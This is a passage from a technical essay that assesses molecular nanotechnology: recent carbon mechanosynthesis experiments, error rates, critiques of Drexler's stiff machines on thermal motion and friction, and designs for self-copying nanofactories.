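Cowie and colleagues followed in May 2026 with the harder job of adding atoms. They again began with hydrogen-covered silicon, which is fairly unreactive. The silicon atoms at the surface lie in rows separated by troughs. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving two silicon atoms with a spare bond each. Then they brought up a tool with its iodine cap removed and ran the approach-and-withdrawal cycle at zero voltage.

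The team's simulations suggest that the carbon pair first stands upright on one of the two silicon atoms. As the tool draws away, the pair appears to tip over the trough, and its free end bonds to the other silicon atom. The surrounding hydrogen leaves that end no other easy place to bond.

A carbon pair ended up across the trough in 184 of 197 attempts. The team repeated the process with fresh tools to place pairs side by side, and then arranged nine pairs (18 carbon atoms) in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

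These experiments bear directly on Smalley's argument that a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site. The operator controls the position of one molecule, and the team chooses beforehand which of the neighbouring atoms can react. Smalley was right that the surrounding atoms matter, but nobody has to hold them in place during the reaction. The experiments also use no liquid, although the tool ends in the kind of bare, reactive carbon atom that Smalley thought nobody could direct without an enzyme.

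The paper's most important result for molecular nanotechnology is that the team could build on carbon it had already placed. When the team brought a second tool up to a carbon pair on the surface, the pair on the tool bonded to the one on the surface. In the simulations, one end of the old pair comes loose from the silicon as the tool withdraws, leaving a chain of four carbon atoms stretched between the surface and the tool. The germanium–carbon bond holding the chain to the tool then breaks, and the chain drops across the trough. The team made two of these chains next to each other, a pattern of eight carbon atoms that took four transfers.

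Across the four kinds of transfer, 24 of 351 attempts failed. In nine of the failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of leaving its carbon. The team believes the tool pulled out a silicon atom only once. Most of the other failures gave results that the team saw only once and could not explain.

None of these images directly shows which element an atom is. The team infers what it has made by comparing the images with simulated ones and by watching how the tool's imaging changes after each reaction. Microscopists have misread images before. Alonso Perez and colleagues recall that in 2013 and 2014 several groups, including their own, took bright lines between neighbouring molecules for images of hydrogen bonds. Other researchers then showed that a flexible molecule at the end of the tip can produce such lines by bending, even where no bond exists. CBN's images also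 come from molecules that can bend.

There is good supporting evidence for the carbon pairs, however, because the company has also made them in another way. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, started with acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon. They stripped off the hydrogen with electrons from a microscope tip, which left, among other things, a feature spanning the trough between two rows. Further pulses switched it between three forms, as expected of a carbon pair that can sit in three positions. With the gentler of their two methods, they saw acetylene convert to this feature only six times, but the feature could be little else given that starting material. This method cannot replace the tool because the acetylene lands at random.

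The four-carbon chain is less certainly identified. Nobody had reported such a chain before, and the real image lacks a dark line that appears in the simulated one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing line to limited resolution, which is plausible.

### A tool for taking silicon away

The same germanium tool did much worse on bare silicon than on patterned silicon, where it had succeeded 93 percent of the time. In the June 2026 paper, Blue and colleagues report that it left its carbon on the bare surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. Patterning the surface therefore made a large difference without any change to the tool. On bare silicon, the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon. When the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions, because a bare surface has spare bonds in every direction. The team could rarely complete more than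 about five reactions in a row with the intended result.

A better tool for removing silicon was easy to design. The team replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which strengthened the bond to the load from 5.21 to 5.49 eV. They also shortened the legs to reduce the number of ways the molecule could sit on the surface. The new tool was meant to keep its carbon pair and pull the silicon atom away with it, and it did so in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 K and 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. This result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.8 percent, but the difference from the germanium tool is far too large to be due to chance.

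At 77 K the team removed about ten silicon atoms one after another to cut an L-shaped hole. Sometimes a pull loosened a second atom, which stayed on the surface as debris, and the operator could remove it with another tool. Blue and colleagues call this a preliminary form of error correction.

Choosing which atoms to remove does not always determine the resulting structure, though. When the team removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms that had been paired with them moved together and formed a new dimer across the trough. This was harmless and even useful here, but a designer has to predict both whether each removal will work and what the remaining atoms will do afterwards.

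CBN has filed patents on parts of this work and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, so outsiders can judge the published images and counts but cannot freely use the data to check the number of attempts.

### How errors add up

Success rates above 90 percent sound high, and for a first demonstration they are. But someone who wants a finished object needs every step to work, and the chances multiply. The figures from Cowie and colleagues for the eight-carbon pattern show how quickly this happens:

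| Step | Successful attempts | Success rate | Chance that all steps so far have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 91.8% | 83.4% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84.4% | 70.4% |

An operator who starts with two well-prepared sites would therefore finish the pattern about 70 percent of the time. The last step has the lowest success rate, perhaps because the site is more crowded by then. The tool can bond to the finished neighboring chain instead of its target, or the new chain can bond to the old one. With only 32 attempts, some of the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, larger structures will be harder to build than the early steps suggest.

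If every step succeeds with probability *p*, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 93.4 percent, the success rate for placing a single carbon pair, a run of 100 steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A part that takes a million steps has even odds of coming out right only if the error rate is about 7 in 10 million, which is some 95,000 times lower than the rate for placing a carbon pair. In diamond, a million atoms would fill a cube only about 18 nanometres on a side.

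Drexler's design requires more than this. To average one error per 176-billion-atom block in *Nanosystems*, a machine that placed atoms one at a time could make at most about six errors per trillion placements.

At 4 K, errors from heat should be negligible. Even if an unwanted reaction's energy barrier were only 0.005 eV higher than the wanted reaction's, it would occur no more than about 7 times in 10 million. Heat is therefore unlikely to explain CBN's failures. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the unwanted hydrogen transfers may happen because the tool flexes sideways, the operator's aim is slightly off, or hydrogen passes through the energy barrier by quantum tunnelling. Better engineering might reduce the first two problems. At room temperature, heat would cause additional errors, and keeping those below the same rate would require a barrier difference of about 0.37 eV at every step.

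This calculation assumes that nobody repairs failed sites. If a failed attempt always left the site unharmed, and the next attempt had the same chance of success, six tries per site at 93.4 percent each would bring the failure rate well below 7 in 10 million. Some failures are close to being this harmless. When the tool accidentally pulls a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, an operator could in principle put one back, as the two groups did in 2017. But nobody has reported a way to remove a carbon chain that has bonded in the wrong place. The operator also has to notice each error, which at present means taking an image after every attempt, and that would probably be impractical in a factory.

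It may be possible to close the gap, but probably not through better aim alone. A builder of large parts would need a quick way to detect common errors and a repair for each kind, or else designs that still work with some atoms out of place.

### What the experiments leave open

Other laboratories are trying to build upwards. For their 2026 review, Alonso Perez and colleagues pushed a tip several nanometres into copper to load it with atoms, then set the atoms down on a copper surface one at a time. They built a compact triangle of three atoms, which cannot be made by pushing atoms sideways because the third atom always ends up in a line with the other two. They have tentative evidence of a fourth atom on top. They rarely placed single atoms reliably, although they note that another group has done so consistently over hundreds of attempts.

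Much of the recent progress elsewhere has been in automation. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to move single silver atoms and to lift molecules out of a layer one by one. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that can manipulate individual molecules. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether an AI that controlled the tip and corrected errors could make something like Drexler's nanofactory achievable. They add that the AI would have to recognise what it was looking at and decide what to do next.

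As recently as 2023, diamond mechanosynthesis looked like an abandoned line of research. Moriarty said that year that nobody had built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that routinely picking up and dropping atoms was much harder than pushing them around. The CBN experiments have since made his second point out of date, at least for carbon pairs on silicon. Whether his first point is also out of date depends on what counts as three-dimensional. The team bonded one load of carbon to another to make a chain of four atoms that stands above the surrounding surface. But both ends of the chain are attached to the silicon, and CBN has not built a second layer on top.

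His 2005 complaint was about diamond, and it still holds for diamond. CBN has put small groups of carbon on silicon, which is very different from growing a solid in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. With CBN's inverted microscope, an operator would not have to repair tips on diamond, which was one of the problems that defeated the Nottingham group, but would still need a clean, flat diamond terrace to build on. Barrera and colleagues expect their method to carry over easily to other semiconductors, but their experiments used silicon.

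CBN has also worked only at temperatures far below room temperature, which is close to 300 K. It has placed carbon only at about 4 K and removed silicon at up to 77 K. Its tool molecules might survive at room temperature, but they would flex far more, and the half-finished structures would have more ways to rearrange.

CBN has not yet made a machine or a part of one. The tools that made its carbon patterns were themselves made by ordinary chemistry, and each delivers one load, like the single-shot stapler in Drexler's comparison. For bootstrapping to begin, a product of mechanosynthesis would have to do a job that now requires chemists or the microscope, such as holding a tool or recharging a spent one.

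## Whether stiff molecular machines would run as designed

Even if a factory could make every part in *Nanosystems* with each atom in its place, the gears, bearings and arms would have to work at a size where heat shakes everything and nearby surfaces attract each other. Critics have found no physical law that rules such machines out, but they have given good reasons to expect them to run slower and hotter than Drexler calculated, and to be hard to keep clean. Nobody has built one, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and measurements on carbon nanotubes.

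### How far heat moves a part

A part fixed in a machine behaves like a weight on a spring. Its stiffness, *s*, is the force that pushes it out of place divided by the distance it moves, in newtons per metre (N/m). Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT*, and a spring displaced by a distance *x* stores ½*sx*². Setting the two equal gives the part's root-mean-square displacement, which is its typical distance from where it should be:

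*x* = √(*kT*/*s*)

At 300 K, *kT* is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so thermal motion displaces a part with a stiffness of 10 N/m by about 0.02 nanometres and a part with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m by about 0.2 nanometres. A carbon–carbon bond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the stiff part stays well within one bond length of its target, but the soft one often moves far enough to reach the wrong atom.

Stiffness is therefore another reason, besides strong bonds, to build with diamond-like solids. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 across, about the size of the robot arm in *Nanosystems*, would have a stiffness of about 120 N/m at its free end. Many proteins are roughly a thousand times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod of the same size would have a stiffness of about 0.1 N/m. Shape matters as much as material, since halving the rod's diameter makes it sixteen times easier to bend and doubling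 its length makes it eight times easier. Cold can also substitute for stiffness. At 4.4 K, the temperature of CBN's first experiments, a part with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m would stray by only about 0.025 nanometres.

A little extra stiffness prevents many errors, because the probability of a large thermal displacement falls roughly exponentially as stiffness increases. At 10 N/m, the chance of finding the part more than 0.1 nanometres off target along a given line is about nine in ten million. At 20 N/m it is about four in a trillion, which is close to the error rate that Drexler's diamond blocks would need. The designer could double the stiffness by making the arm 19 percent thicker.

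But these figures assume that only the arm moves. Muireall, a critic who has examined the physics of *Nanosystems* in online discussions, objects that the book mainly considers parts and their contacts in isolation, and that everything looks much worse when the whole machine moves together. A stiff arm is of little use if the workpiece sways. If the arm has a stiffness of 20 N/m and the workpiece is mounted at 1 N/m, the distance between them varies by about 0.066 nanometres, and they are out of line by more than 0.1 nanometres about one time in eight. Muireall also doubts that long, thin parts would resist twisting well enough.

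Defenders of Drexler point out that scanning probe microscopes already position tips with atomic precision at room temperature, which disproves the claim that heat makes such precision impossible. The microscopes are weaker evidence about a machine made entirely of small parts, because only the last few nanometres of the tip are that small and the rest is a large, rigid instrument. Thermal motion does not make stiff machines physically impossible, but nobody has tested whether a complete one could be stiff enough at every joint and mounting.

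### The case for soft machines

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, thinks Drexler took too much from ordinary mechanical engineering. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them. But he argues that cells use the physics of their scale, whereas a stiff machine has to work against it.

One part of that physics is Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules as their neighbours collide with them. In a cell, it carries molecules to where they react, without any conveyor. Viscosity, a liquid's resistance to flow, also matters far more for small things. A diamond ball 100 nanometres across, moving through water at a centimetre a second, would coast only about 0.02 nanometres after the push stopped, so a flywheel or a swinging arm would be useless there.

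Surface forces also matter more at small scales. A cube 10 nanometres wide has ten million times as much surface per unit of volume as a cube 10 centimetres wide, so attractions that are negligible in a car engine may jam a tiny one. Proteins use the same attractions to fold up and to bind to specific molecules. Because they are flexible, they can do work by changing shape.

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog, Jones calls Drexler's book *Nanosystems* careful and says its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. But he objects that some of its estimates, though plausible when Drexler made them, need revising in light of later research, and that many vital components are still "black boxes". Moriarty, commenting on the post, agreed that the physics had no obvious flaws but thought Drexler had not worked out the chemistry in enough detail. Rintamaki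 (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, replies that the book already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty and error correction. He concludes that its mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than it suggests.

Drexler complained to Jones that biology is a poor guide to what is best at this scale, because evolution never had the chance to produce machines that work without water. Jones answered that the best design depends on the environment. He would not rule out stiff machines at 3 K in an ultra-high vacuum, but he thought machines able to work in ordinary conditions were much more interesting, especially for medicine.

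One of Jones's readers pointed out that this leaves out an obvious possibility, a machine that could work at room temperature with a dry interior and a sealed outer wall. Freitas had designed an artificial red blood cell, the respirocyte, on this principle. Jones replied that proteins in body fluids stick to almost any surface, and that they could set off the body's defences and clog the valves and filters through which the device exchanges material with the blood. The reader suggested putting a soft coating over the hard shell, and noted that a respirocyte only has to let through oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose, which are all far smaller than proteins. Freitas had also considered mechanical scrapers to keep the surface clean.

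A sealed interior would avoid most of the problems Jones raises about water. It also makes cleanliness essential, because a stray molecule can jam a machine whose parts are only a few atoms apart. The danger comes from molecules that leak through a seal, come off the walls or arrive with the raw materials. Leftover gas is much less of a concern. At room temperature and the pressure in CBN's vacuum chamber, the chance of finding a gas molecule in a space 100 nanometres wide at any given moment would be less than one in a hundred million.

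The soft-machine argument therefore doesn't show that a factory inside a sealed box is physically impossible, and the factory could even be kept cold. A cold factory could make products that work in a warm room, so Jones's conclusion that machines limited to cold and vacuum would have almost no economic importance doesn't follow. But if a product has to move through blood, rain or dust, its outer surface and moving openings must survive conditions that the sealed interior avoids, and no experiment has shown a diamondoid machine doing that. Yudkowsky's GPU-burning machines would have to survive such conditions all over the world.

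### Whether a small piece of diamond keeps its shape

An atom at a freshly cut diamond surface has lost at least one of its four neighbours, which leaves it with an unpaired electron. Such atoms often shift and bond to each other, forming a new arrangement called a surface reconstruction. The tilted pairs of atoms on bare silicon are one example. The change affects only a thin surface layer of a large crystal, but that layer may make up most of a machine part a few nanometres wide.

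Jones used diamond as his example. He wrote that the outer layer or two of carbon atoms in a very small, round diamond crystal will spontaneously turn into graphite. That would ruin a gear whose teeth are only an atom or two high.

Adamantane is the usual counterexample to the claim that small size alone makes diamond rearrange. It is the smallest possible piece of diamond, a cage of ten carbon atoms. Sixteen hydrogen atoms use up all the spare bonds on its surface. Chemists can melt it at about 270 °C and let it crystallise again without it turning into graphite.

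Jones's example and the adamantane example are both correct, because Jones's surface is bare and adamantane is capped with hydrogen. Drexler's designs cap their surfaces with hydrogen or other atoms. Capped diamond is one of the few surfaces that keep the arrangement of the crystal beneath them and have no spare bonds, which helps explain why Moriarty approved of diamond but not of extending the method to other materials. Phoenix argued in the comments on Jones's post that the exact chemistry mattered less than the engineering. Moriarty replied that he expected each new material to have its own surface problems.

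Reconstruction therefore does not physically prevent a finished, fully capped diamond part. The untested cases are parts that must be bare somewhere, such as the working end of a tool, and parts still under construction. When CBN removed two silicon atoms, their former partners formed a new pair, which shows how an unfinished surface can change between steps. A designer also has to allow for effects that change a part's behaviour but keep its shape. Muireall notes that almost any material can become noticeably piezoelectric at this scale, meaning that bending it produces a voltage and a voltage bends it. This can make a part stiffer or softer than a calculation based on bulk diamond predicts.

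### Why mismatched surfaces slide

Atoms form bumps on a smooth surface, like those on an egg box. Two egg boxes of the same pattern lock together when stacked, and pushing the upper one sideways means lifting all its bumps at once. If the upper box's bumps have a different spacing, some are always climbing while others descend, so the sideways forces on them nearly cancel. Physicists call two surfaces with mismatched spacings incommensurate, and call the very low friction that can result superlubricity.

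Drexler designed his bearings with mismatched patterns of atoms on the shaft and the ring around it. One of them, described in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), has 206 atoms and a shaft that turns inside a ring 2.2 nanometres across. The shaft's pattern repeats six times around the circle and the ring's fourteen times. The combined pattern repeats 42 times per turn, so the shaft meets 42 very shallow bumps instead of a few deep ones. Freitas puts the barrier to turning such a bearing at about 0.001 *kT*, so heat alone would carry the shaft over it.

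Early theory was encouraging. According to Physics Today's *Superlubricity frictions vanishing act*, the physicist Jeffrey Sokoloff predicted in 1990 that friction between mismatched crystals would be 13 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) lower than between matched ones. Experiments have since confirmed the basic effect, called superlubricity. In one described in APS's *Slip Sliding Away*, graphite layers about a thousandth of a millimetre wide slid over each other more than a million times faster than in earlier tests. Surfaces that precise do not have to seize up, which answers the simplest version of the objection about sticking. Freitas and Merkle add that the tiny silicon machines in which engineers had seen parts stick were very rough at the atomic scale.

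However, a low barrier does not guarantee low friction. A shaft regains the energy it uses to climb a bump as it goes down the other side. Friction permanently drains energy from the shaft's motion by setting the surrounding atoms vibrating, which turns the energy into heat. This could happen even in a bearing with no bumps.

### Friction in nanotube bearings

The closest thing to one of Drexler's bearings that experimenters can make is a carbon nanotube inside a slightly wider one. Each tube is a rolled sheet of strongly bonded carbon, and the two tubes attract each other only weakly. John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one tube inside another in 2000. Foresight Institute's *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (2000) reports that a commentary published with their paper said Drexler had foreseen the technique.

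Muireall says that even these bearings, which should be among the best possible, seem to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures. This is hard to check because published values differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, as Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) found in *Mechanism of friction in rotating carbon nanotube bearings*. Some researchers had calculated the force needed to climb the bumps and reported it as friction. Others used different units, or controlled the simulated temperature with a method that itself slowed the tube down.

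When Cook and colleagues compared only simulations of tubes that were actually rotating, the disagreement shrank to a factor of about 1,000. They then ran four kinds of simulation with the same settings, and the results agreed to within a factor of ten. Friction rose in proportion to both speed and temperature. But they could compare their results with only one laboratory measurement of a rotating nanotube. Their slowest tube also turned 25 billion times a second, far faster than the bearings in *Nanosystems*.

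Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, found a way to simulate slower motion. The collisions that slow a rotor also make its speed jitter, and the fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates the friction to the jitter. Hogg and colleagues could therefore calculate the friction from a tenth of a nanosecond of simulated motion, without waiting for the tube to slow down. Their tube turned 8 billion times a second, and its friction matched what Cook and colleagues had found.

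They also simulated a joint with no sliding surfaces, in which a small diamond rotor hangs between two short carbon axles and turns on single bonds. The joint had about 120 times less friction than the nanotubes. Nobody can yet make this molecule, and Hogg works at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which favours Drexler's programme. Still, the result means that the friction in nanotubes is not the lowest possible.

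These numbers can be compared with an estimate from *Nanosystems*, quoted in *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, for a telescoping arm 100 nanometres long and 30 across, with seven sliding interfaces. Extending at a centimetre a second with no load, the arm would lose about 0.1 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) to friction, which corresponds to a total drag of 10 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton). If the interfaces ran the whole length of the arm, the drag would be about 150 newtons per square metre of contact.

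The nanotube friction that Hogg and colleagues calculated is about 2 newtons per square metre when scaled to the same speed and area. This comparison suggests that Drexler's estimate was too high, and it does not support Muireall's claim. It is a rough comparison, because the arm's losses may include more than plain sliding and the simulated tube moved thousands of times faster.

In 2013 Nanowerk reported on an experiment in which researchers pulled the inner tubes out of double-walled nanotubes up to a centimetre long. The inner tubes resisted with an average force of about 3 nanonewtons (billionths of a newton), and sometimes with as little as 1. Taken at face value, 3 nanonewtons is about 2,000 times the drag per interface implied by Drexler's figure for the arm.

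But most of that force may not be friction. It stayed almost the same whether the tubes overlapped by tens of nanometres or by a few millimetres, so it can hardly have come from rubbing along the whole contact. Cook and colleagues note that two nested tubes attract each other, so pulling one out takes energy, which the tube would return when it slid back in. A rotating tube avoids this problem because its area of contact never changes. However, the ends of a short bearing are large relative to its length, and Muireall is right that friction at edges is important and difficult to calculate.

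Other molecular bearings have done worse than predicted. Early simulations suggested that a layer of ball-shaped C60 molecules would act like ball bearings, with a friction coefficient (the sideways force divided by the load) of 0.01 to 0.02. According to *Molecular rolling friction* (2008), the lowest value in experiments was about 0.15, which is worse than ordinary oil. As a roller shrinks, its attraction to the surface becomes the main source of friction. High sliding speeds can also increase friction. In simulations at Berkeley Lab, friction between nanotubes rose sharply when the sliding speed came close to the speed of certain vibrations in the tubes.

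So the available figures do not confirm that nanotube friction is orders of magnitude above Drexler's estimates, but they do not rule it out for real bearings, which have ends, loads and housings. Even if Muireall is right, the result is lower performance. Where drag is proportional to speed, heat output rises with the square of speed, so a machine with a thousand times the expected drag could stay just as cool by running about 32 times slower. If friction alone limited its speed, Drexler's factory would take about four days to make a kilogram of product instead of three hours.

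### Gears, pumps and a mechanical computer

Simulations of machines with many moving parts are less encouraging. Freitas describes a planetary gear that Drexler and Merkle designed, with 3,557 atoms and twelve moving parts. William Goddard's group at Caltech simulated it. Below a billion turns a second, the speed it was designed for, the gear took a few turns to engage and then ran steadily at about 400 K (127 °C). At around 100 billion turns a second, it became unstable. A second version with more atoms was steadier but still slipped at the highest speeds. Goddard suggested that the best molecular gear might look nothing like a large one.

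The pump that Freitas describes did worse. In the simulation it moved neon atoms along a turning screw, as intended, but the screw bent out of shape at both low and high speeds, and moving one atom one nanometre took about 3,000 times *kT*. Freitas and Merkle later cited the gear and pump simulations as evidence that such devices "should function well" even far above their design speeds. The results for the first gear only partly support that claim, and the results for the pump do not support it.

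Simulations can mislead in either direction. Freitas cites work suggesting that ordinary simulations, which treat atoms as classical balls and springs, make energy leak between vibrations too fast, so real parts might run better than simulated ones. Muireall worries about accuracy, because methods that calculate the forces from quantum mechanics have errors of a few percent even on easy properties and are hard to run for more than a few trillionths of a second of simulated motion. Predicting whether a gear will mesh billions of times without a fault may require better methods.

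Muireall's most detailed criticism concerns Drexler's mechanical computer, which stores each bit as the position of a sliding rod. Knobs on one rod block or free another that crosses it. Muireall first argued that Drexler had calculated how heat makes the rods vibrate but not how it makes them slide. Muireall applied the fluctuation–dissipation theorem to Drexler's own figure for friction and estimated that a rod would typically slide about 0.7 nanometres per cycle, enough to flip the bit.

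Another participant objected that springs and stops hold the rod in place, and Muireall conceded the point. For a rod held at rest, friction does not appear in the formula √(*kT*/*s*), and only the stiffness of the stops matters.

The second, stronger version of the argument is about wasted energy. Squeezing even a perfect crystal disturbs its thermal vibrations, and some energy turns into heat as they settle again, an effect called Akhiezer damping. Muireall calculates that Drexler's figure for energy loss is already as low as flawless, solid diamond could reach at the same speed. Rods that slide and collide should lose at least 100 to 1,000 times as much. Drexler had claimed a loss of less than 10^-21 joules per switching operation, about a quarter of *kT*, so the corrected figure would be at least 24 to 240 *kT*.

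According to *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, the computer's moving parts would give off about a million watts per cubic centimetre, while Rintamaki lists Drexler's claimed cooling limit as about 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre. Even on Drexler's figures, such parts could fill no more than a tenth of the space. If they gave off a hundred times as much heat, they would have to run much more slowly or sit much farther apart.

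Muireall accepts that Drexler's computer would eventually work if engineers kept making it larger and slower, but doubts that it would ever compete with transistors. This is a much more serious problem for the computer than for Drexler's factory, because ordinary electronic chips could control the factory's arms and mills.

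## From one tool to a factory that copies itself

A single tool is too slow to make things in bulk, however accurate it is. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that placed a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler assumed, would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble them, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. If 10^18 such devices shared the work, they would finish in 50 seconds.

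The tools are molecules, which chemists can make in enormous numbers. A milligram contains 10^18 molecules if each is 50 times as heavy as a carbon atom. But CBN's microscope brings its tools to the building site one at a time, and a factory would need something like 10^18 arms to move that many separately.

### Sixty doublings

A single machine that builds one copy of itself every 1,000 seconds would take about 32 trillion years to make 10^18 copies. If every copy also starts building, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and passes 10^18 after sixty doublings, which take less than 17 hours.

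The 1,000-second figure comes from Drexler's 1986 book, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. He estimated that a machine able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, allowed a billion to be safe, and divided that by a rate of a million atoms placed per second. A machine's copying time depends on its mass relative to how fast it can build, so every part that does not place atoms slows the growth. At a billion carbon atoms each, 10^18 machines would weigh about 20 kilograms.

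The copies also have to be good enough to make further copies. If the average machine makes less than one working copy before it breaks, the population dies out. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler sketched a minimal assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. According to Freitas and Merkle, it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation, about four copies in five would have no errors. CBN's error rate for placing a carbon pair is several million times the rate Freitas and Merkle gave.

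### The jobs besides placing atoms

Most of a self-copying factory would be there to support the arms. Chapters 11, 13 and 14 of *Nanosystems* cover most of these supporting functions, and later designers have worked on the rest.

| Job | Proposed method | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Purify the feedstock | A series of binding sites that pass on only the right molecule | Proteins in cells do this; nobody has built a stiff version |
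| Recharge spent tools | A cycle of reactions that reloads tools from simple hydrocarbons | Calculations; CBN's tools each deliver one load |
| Position the tools | Stiff arms or conveyor-like mills | Probe microscopes, far larger than the proposed arms |
| Control the arms | One small computer for several thousand arms | Ordinary computers that steer microscopes |
| Find errors | Feel the faces of finished blocks and shut down faulty machines | An operator who takes an image after each attempt |
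| Supply power | Electrostatic motors about 50 nanometres across | Much larger electrostatic motors, made by chip-making methods |
| Remove heat | A liquid carrying tiny capsules of ice through narrow channels | Ordinary liquid cooling |
| Join small parts into large ones | Ridged faces that lock when an arm presses two blocks together | Designs on paper |

The need to recharge tools shows how far the laboratory work is from a factory. If a factory used each of CBN's germanium tools only once, it would discard more than seven kilograms of tools for every kilogram of carbon it placed, and someone would have to make them all by ordinary chemistry. Ralph Merkle has worked out a set of reactions that would recharge the tools inside the machine, but only in theory.

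The mills in Drexler's 1992 factory are fast and need little control, because each station repeats a single bonding step. Freitas and Merkle report that a one-kilogram factory of this type would make a kilogram of products in about an hour, and could therefore copy itself in that time if it could make every component it contains. That condition is demanding, because the mills would have to make all their own parts and those of the arms, pumps, motors and walls, and each new kind of part may need new stations.

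*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix 2003) pointed out that nobody had counted the stations, and that the set might be large and hard to design. It also noted that Drexler had not described how the larger robots would join the parts or what would control the robots. The one-hour figure is therefore a throughput estimate for a factory that has no parts list.

### Phoenix's tabletop factory

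Phoenix chose programmable arms, which are slower than mills but can make many different parts. He assumed a working "fabricator", a machine about 200 nanometres wide that can build objects its own size, including a copy of itself, from supplied chemicals. Nobody has made one. Phoenix did not design one either, because he wanted to find out how hard the rest of the factory would be.

In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes a 200-nanometre block as large as itself, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Small robots press eight blocks together to make one twice as wide, larger robots join eight of those, and so on. After 19 rounds, the result is a cube 10.5 centimetres wide, weighing up to 4 kilograms. This is called convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle calculate that about 30 such rounds would turn one-nanometre blocks into an object a metre across. Phoenix expected blocks to pass through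 the whole factory in a few seconds, so chemistry would take almost all of the time.

Phoenix put that time at three hours. Merkle had calculated that an earlier design would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms, and Phoenix assumed that better control would make placement about ten times faster. He called the result "plausible, though not defensible".

The instructions are surprisingly short because the factory repeats a few patterns many times. Phoenix thought that 100 gigabytes would probably describe all of it, and that a central computer could broadcast this to every part of the factory during each run. Heat is a bigger problem. He allowed about 62 eV for each atom placed, roughly twenty times the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Friction accounts for 25 eV, chemistry for 6 and computing for 6, and the rest is a margin. Making a kilogram of product would then take 140 kilowatt-hours,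 and the factory, a box about a metre wide, would give off nearly 200 kilowatts of heat.

Half of the friction comes from sliding rods that carry instructions to the fabricators, and Muireall thinks Drexler underestimated the losses in such rods by a factor of at least 100. Even if all the friction were 100 times higher, the factory would still be useful, because it could stay within its heat limit by taking about 19 hours for each run instead of three.

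Phoenix planned for damage from natural radiation. He accepted Drexler's assumption that a cubic micron of small parts has up to a 3 percent chance of damage in a year. A single fabricator would very probably last the year, but a cube of machinery five microns wide with no spares would have a 98 percent chance of failing. He therefore gave every group of 8,192 working fabricators another 4,930 as spares. About 10 billion fabricators would still fail in each run of the whole factory. The robots would leave those fabricators' faulty blocks in place and use replacements.

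Chemical mistakes could be much more common than radiation damage, which spoils about one block in ten million during a run. Phoenix relied on Drexler's calculation that for many reactions chemical mistakes would be rarer. If one misplaced atom were enough to spoil a block, the fabricators could make only about one mistake in 10^16 placements without spoiling more blocks than radiation does. Most misplaced atoms would probably do no harm, since Phoenix used mainly solid diamond and avoided features smaller than about a nanometre. But if mistakes spoiled more blocks than radiation did, the factory would need extra machinery to find and discard the bad blocks.

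### Forty days, if nothing goes wrong

Phoenix proposed getting from one fabricator to the tabletop factory through a series of about 60 devices, each building the next one, about twice its size. The first 12 doublings take two runs each, because the fabricators only have to make more fabricators. Later devices also need computers, walls, robots and spares, so each of the last 44 doublings takes at least five runs. The total is 250 to 300 runs of three hours each, which takes a little less than 40 days.

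Phoenix wrote that this holds only if every design works the first time. The same sequence would take more than a year at the speed in Merkle's original calculation, or if engineers needed a week to correct each of the 60 devices. The blogger selenite0, who checked the design, thought it could be made to work but would need a great deal of supporting equipment, and disputed that it could copy itself so quickly.

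Even so, a year is short compared with the decades already spent on mechanosynthesis. Phoenix's main conclusion, that most of the difficulty lies in making the first fabricator, would hold even if his timetable were fairly far off. It would be wrong if the larger devices had faults that nobody could find by simulation, because engineers would then have to find them one device at a time.

Doubling also can't continue indefinitely. By Phoenix's figures, the full output of a one-gigawatt power station would be enough to make about 12,000 factories a day. Beyond that rate, growth depends on how quickly people can supply more electricity and feedstock.

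### Machines that live on sunlight and air

Phoenix's factory cannot do anything without its suppliers. *Nanofactory*, a web page on the Nanofactory Collaboration's version, lists natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main input, and says that the owner must also provide electricity and cooling. Freitas and Merkle use the word "vitamins" for parts that a copying system needs but receives ready-made. In one scheme they describe, robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms on each other's surface, going from one to two, four and eight. The arms assemble parts made in a chip factory and get their power and instructions from outside, so they multiply only while people keep supplying them.

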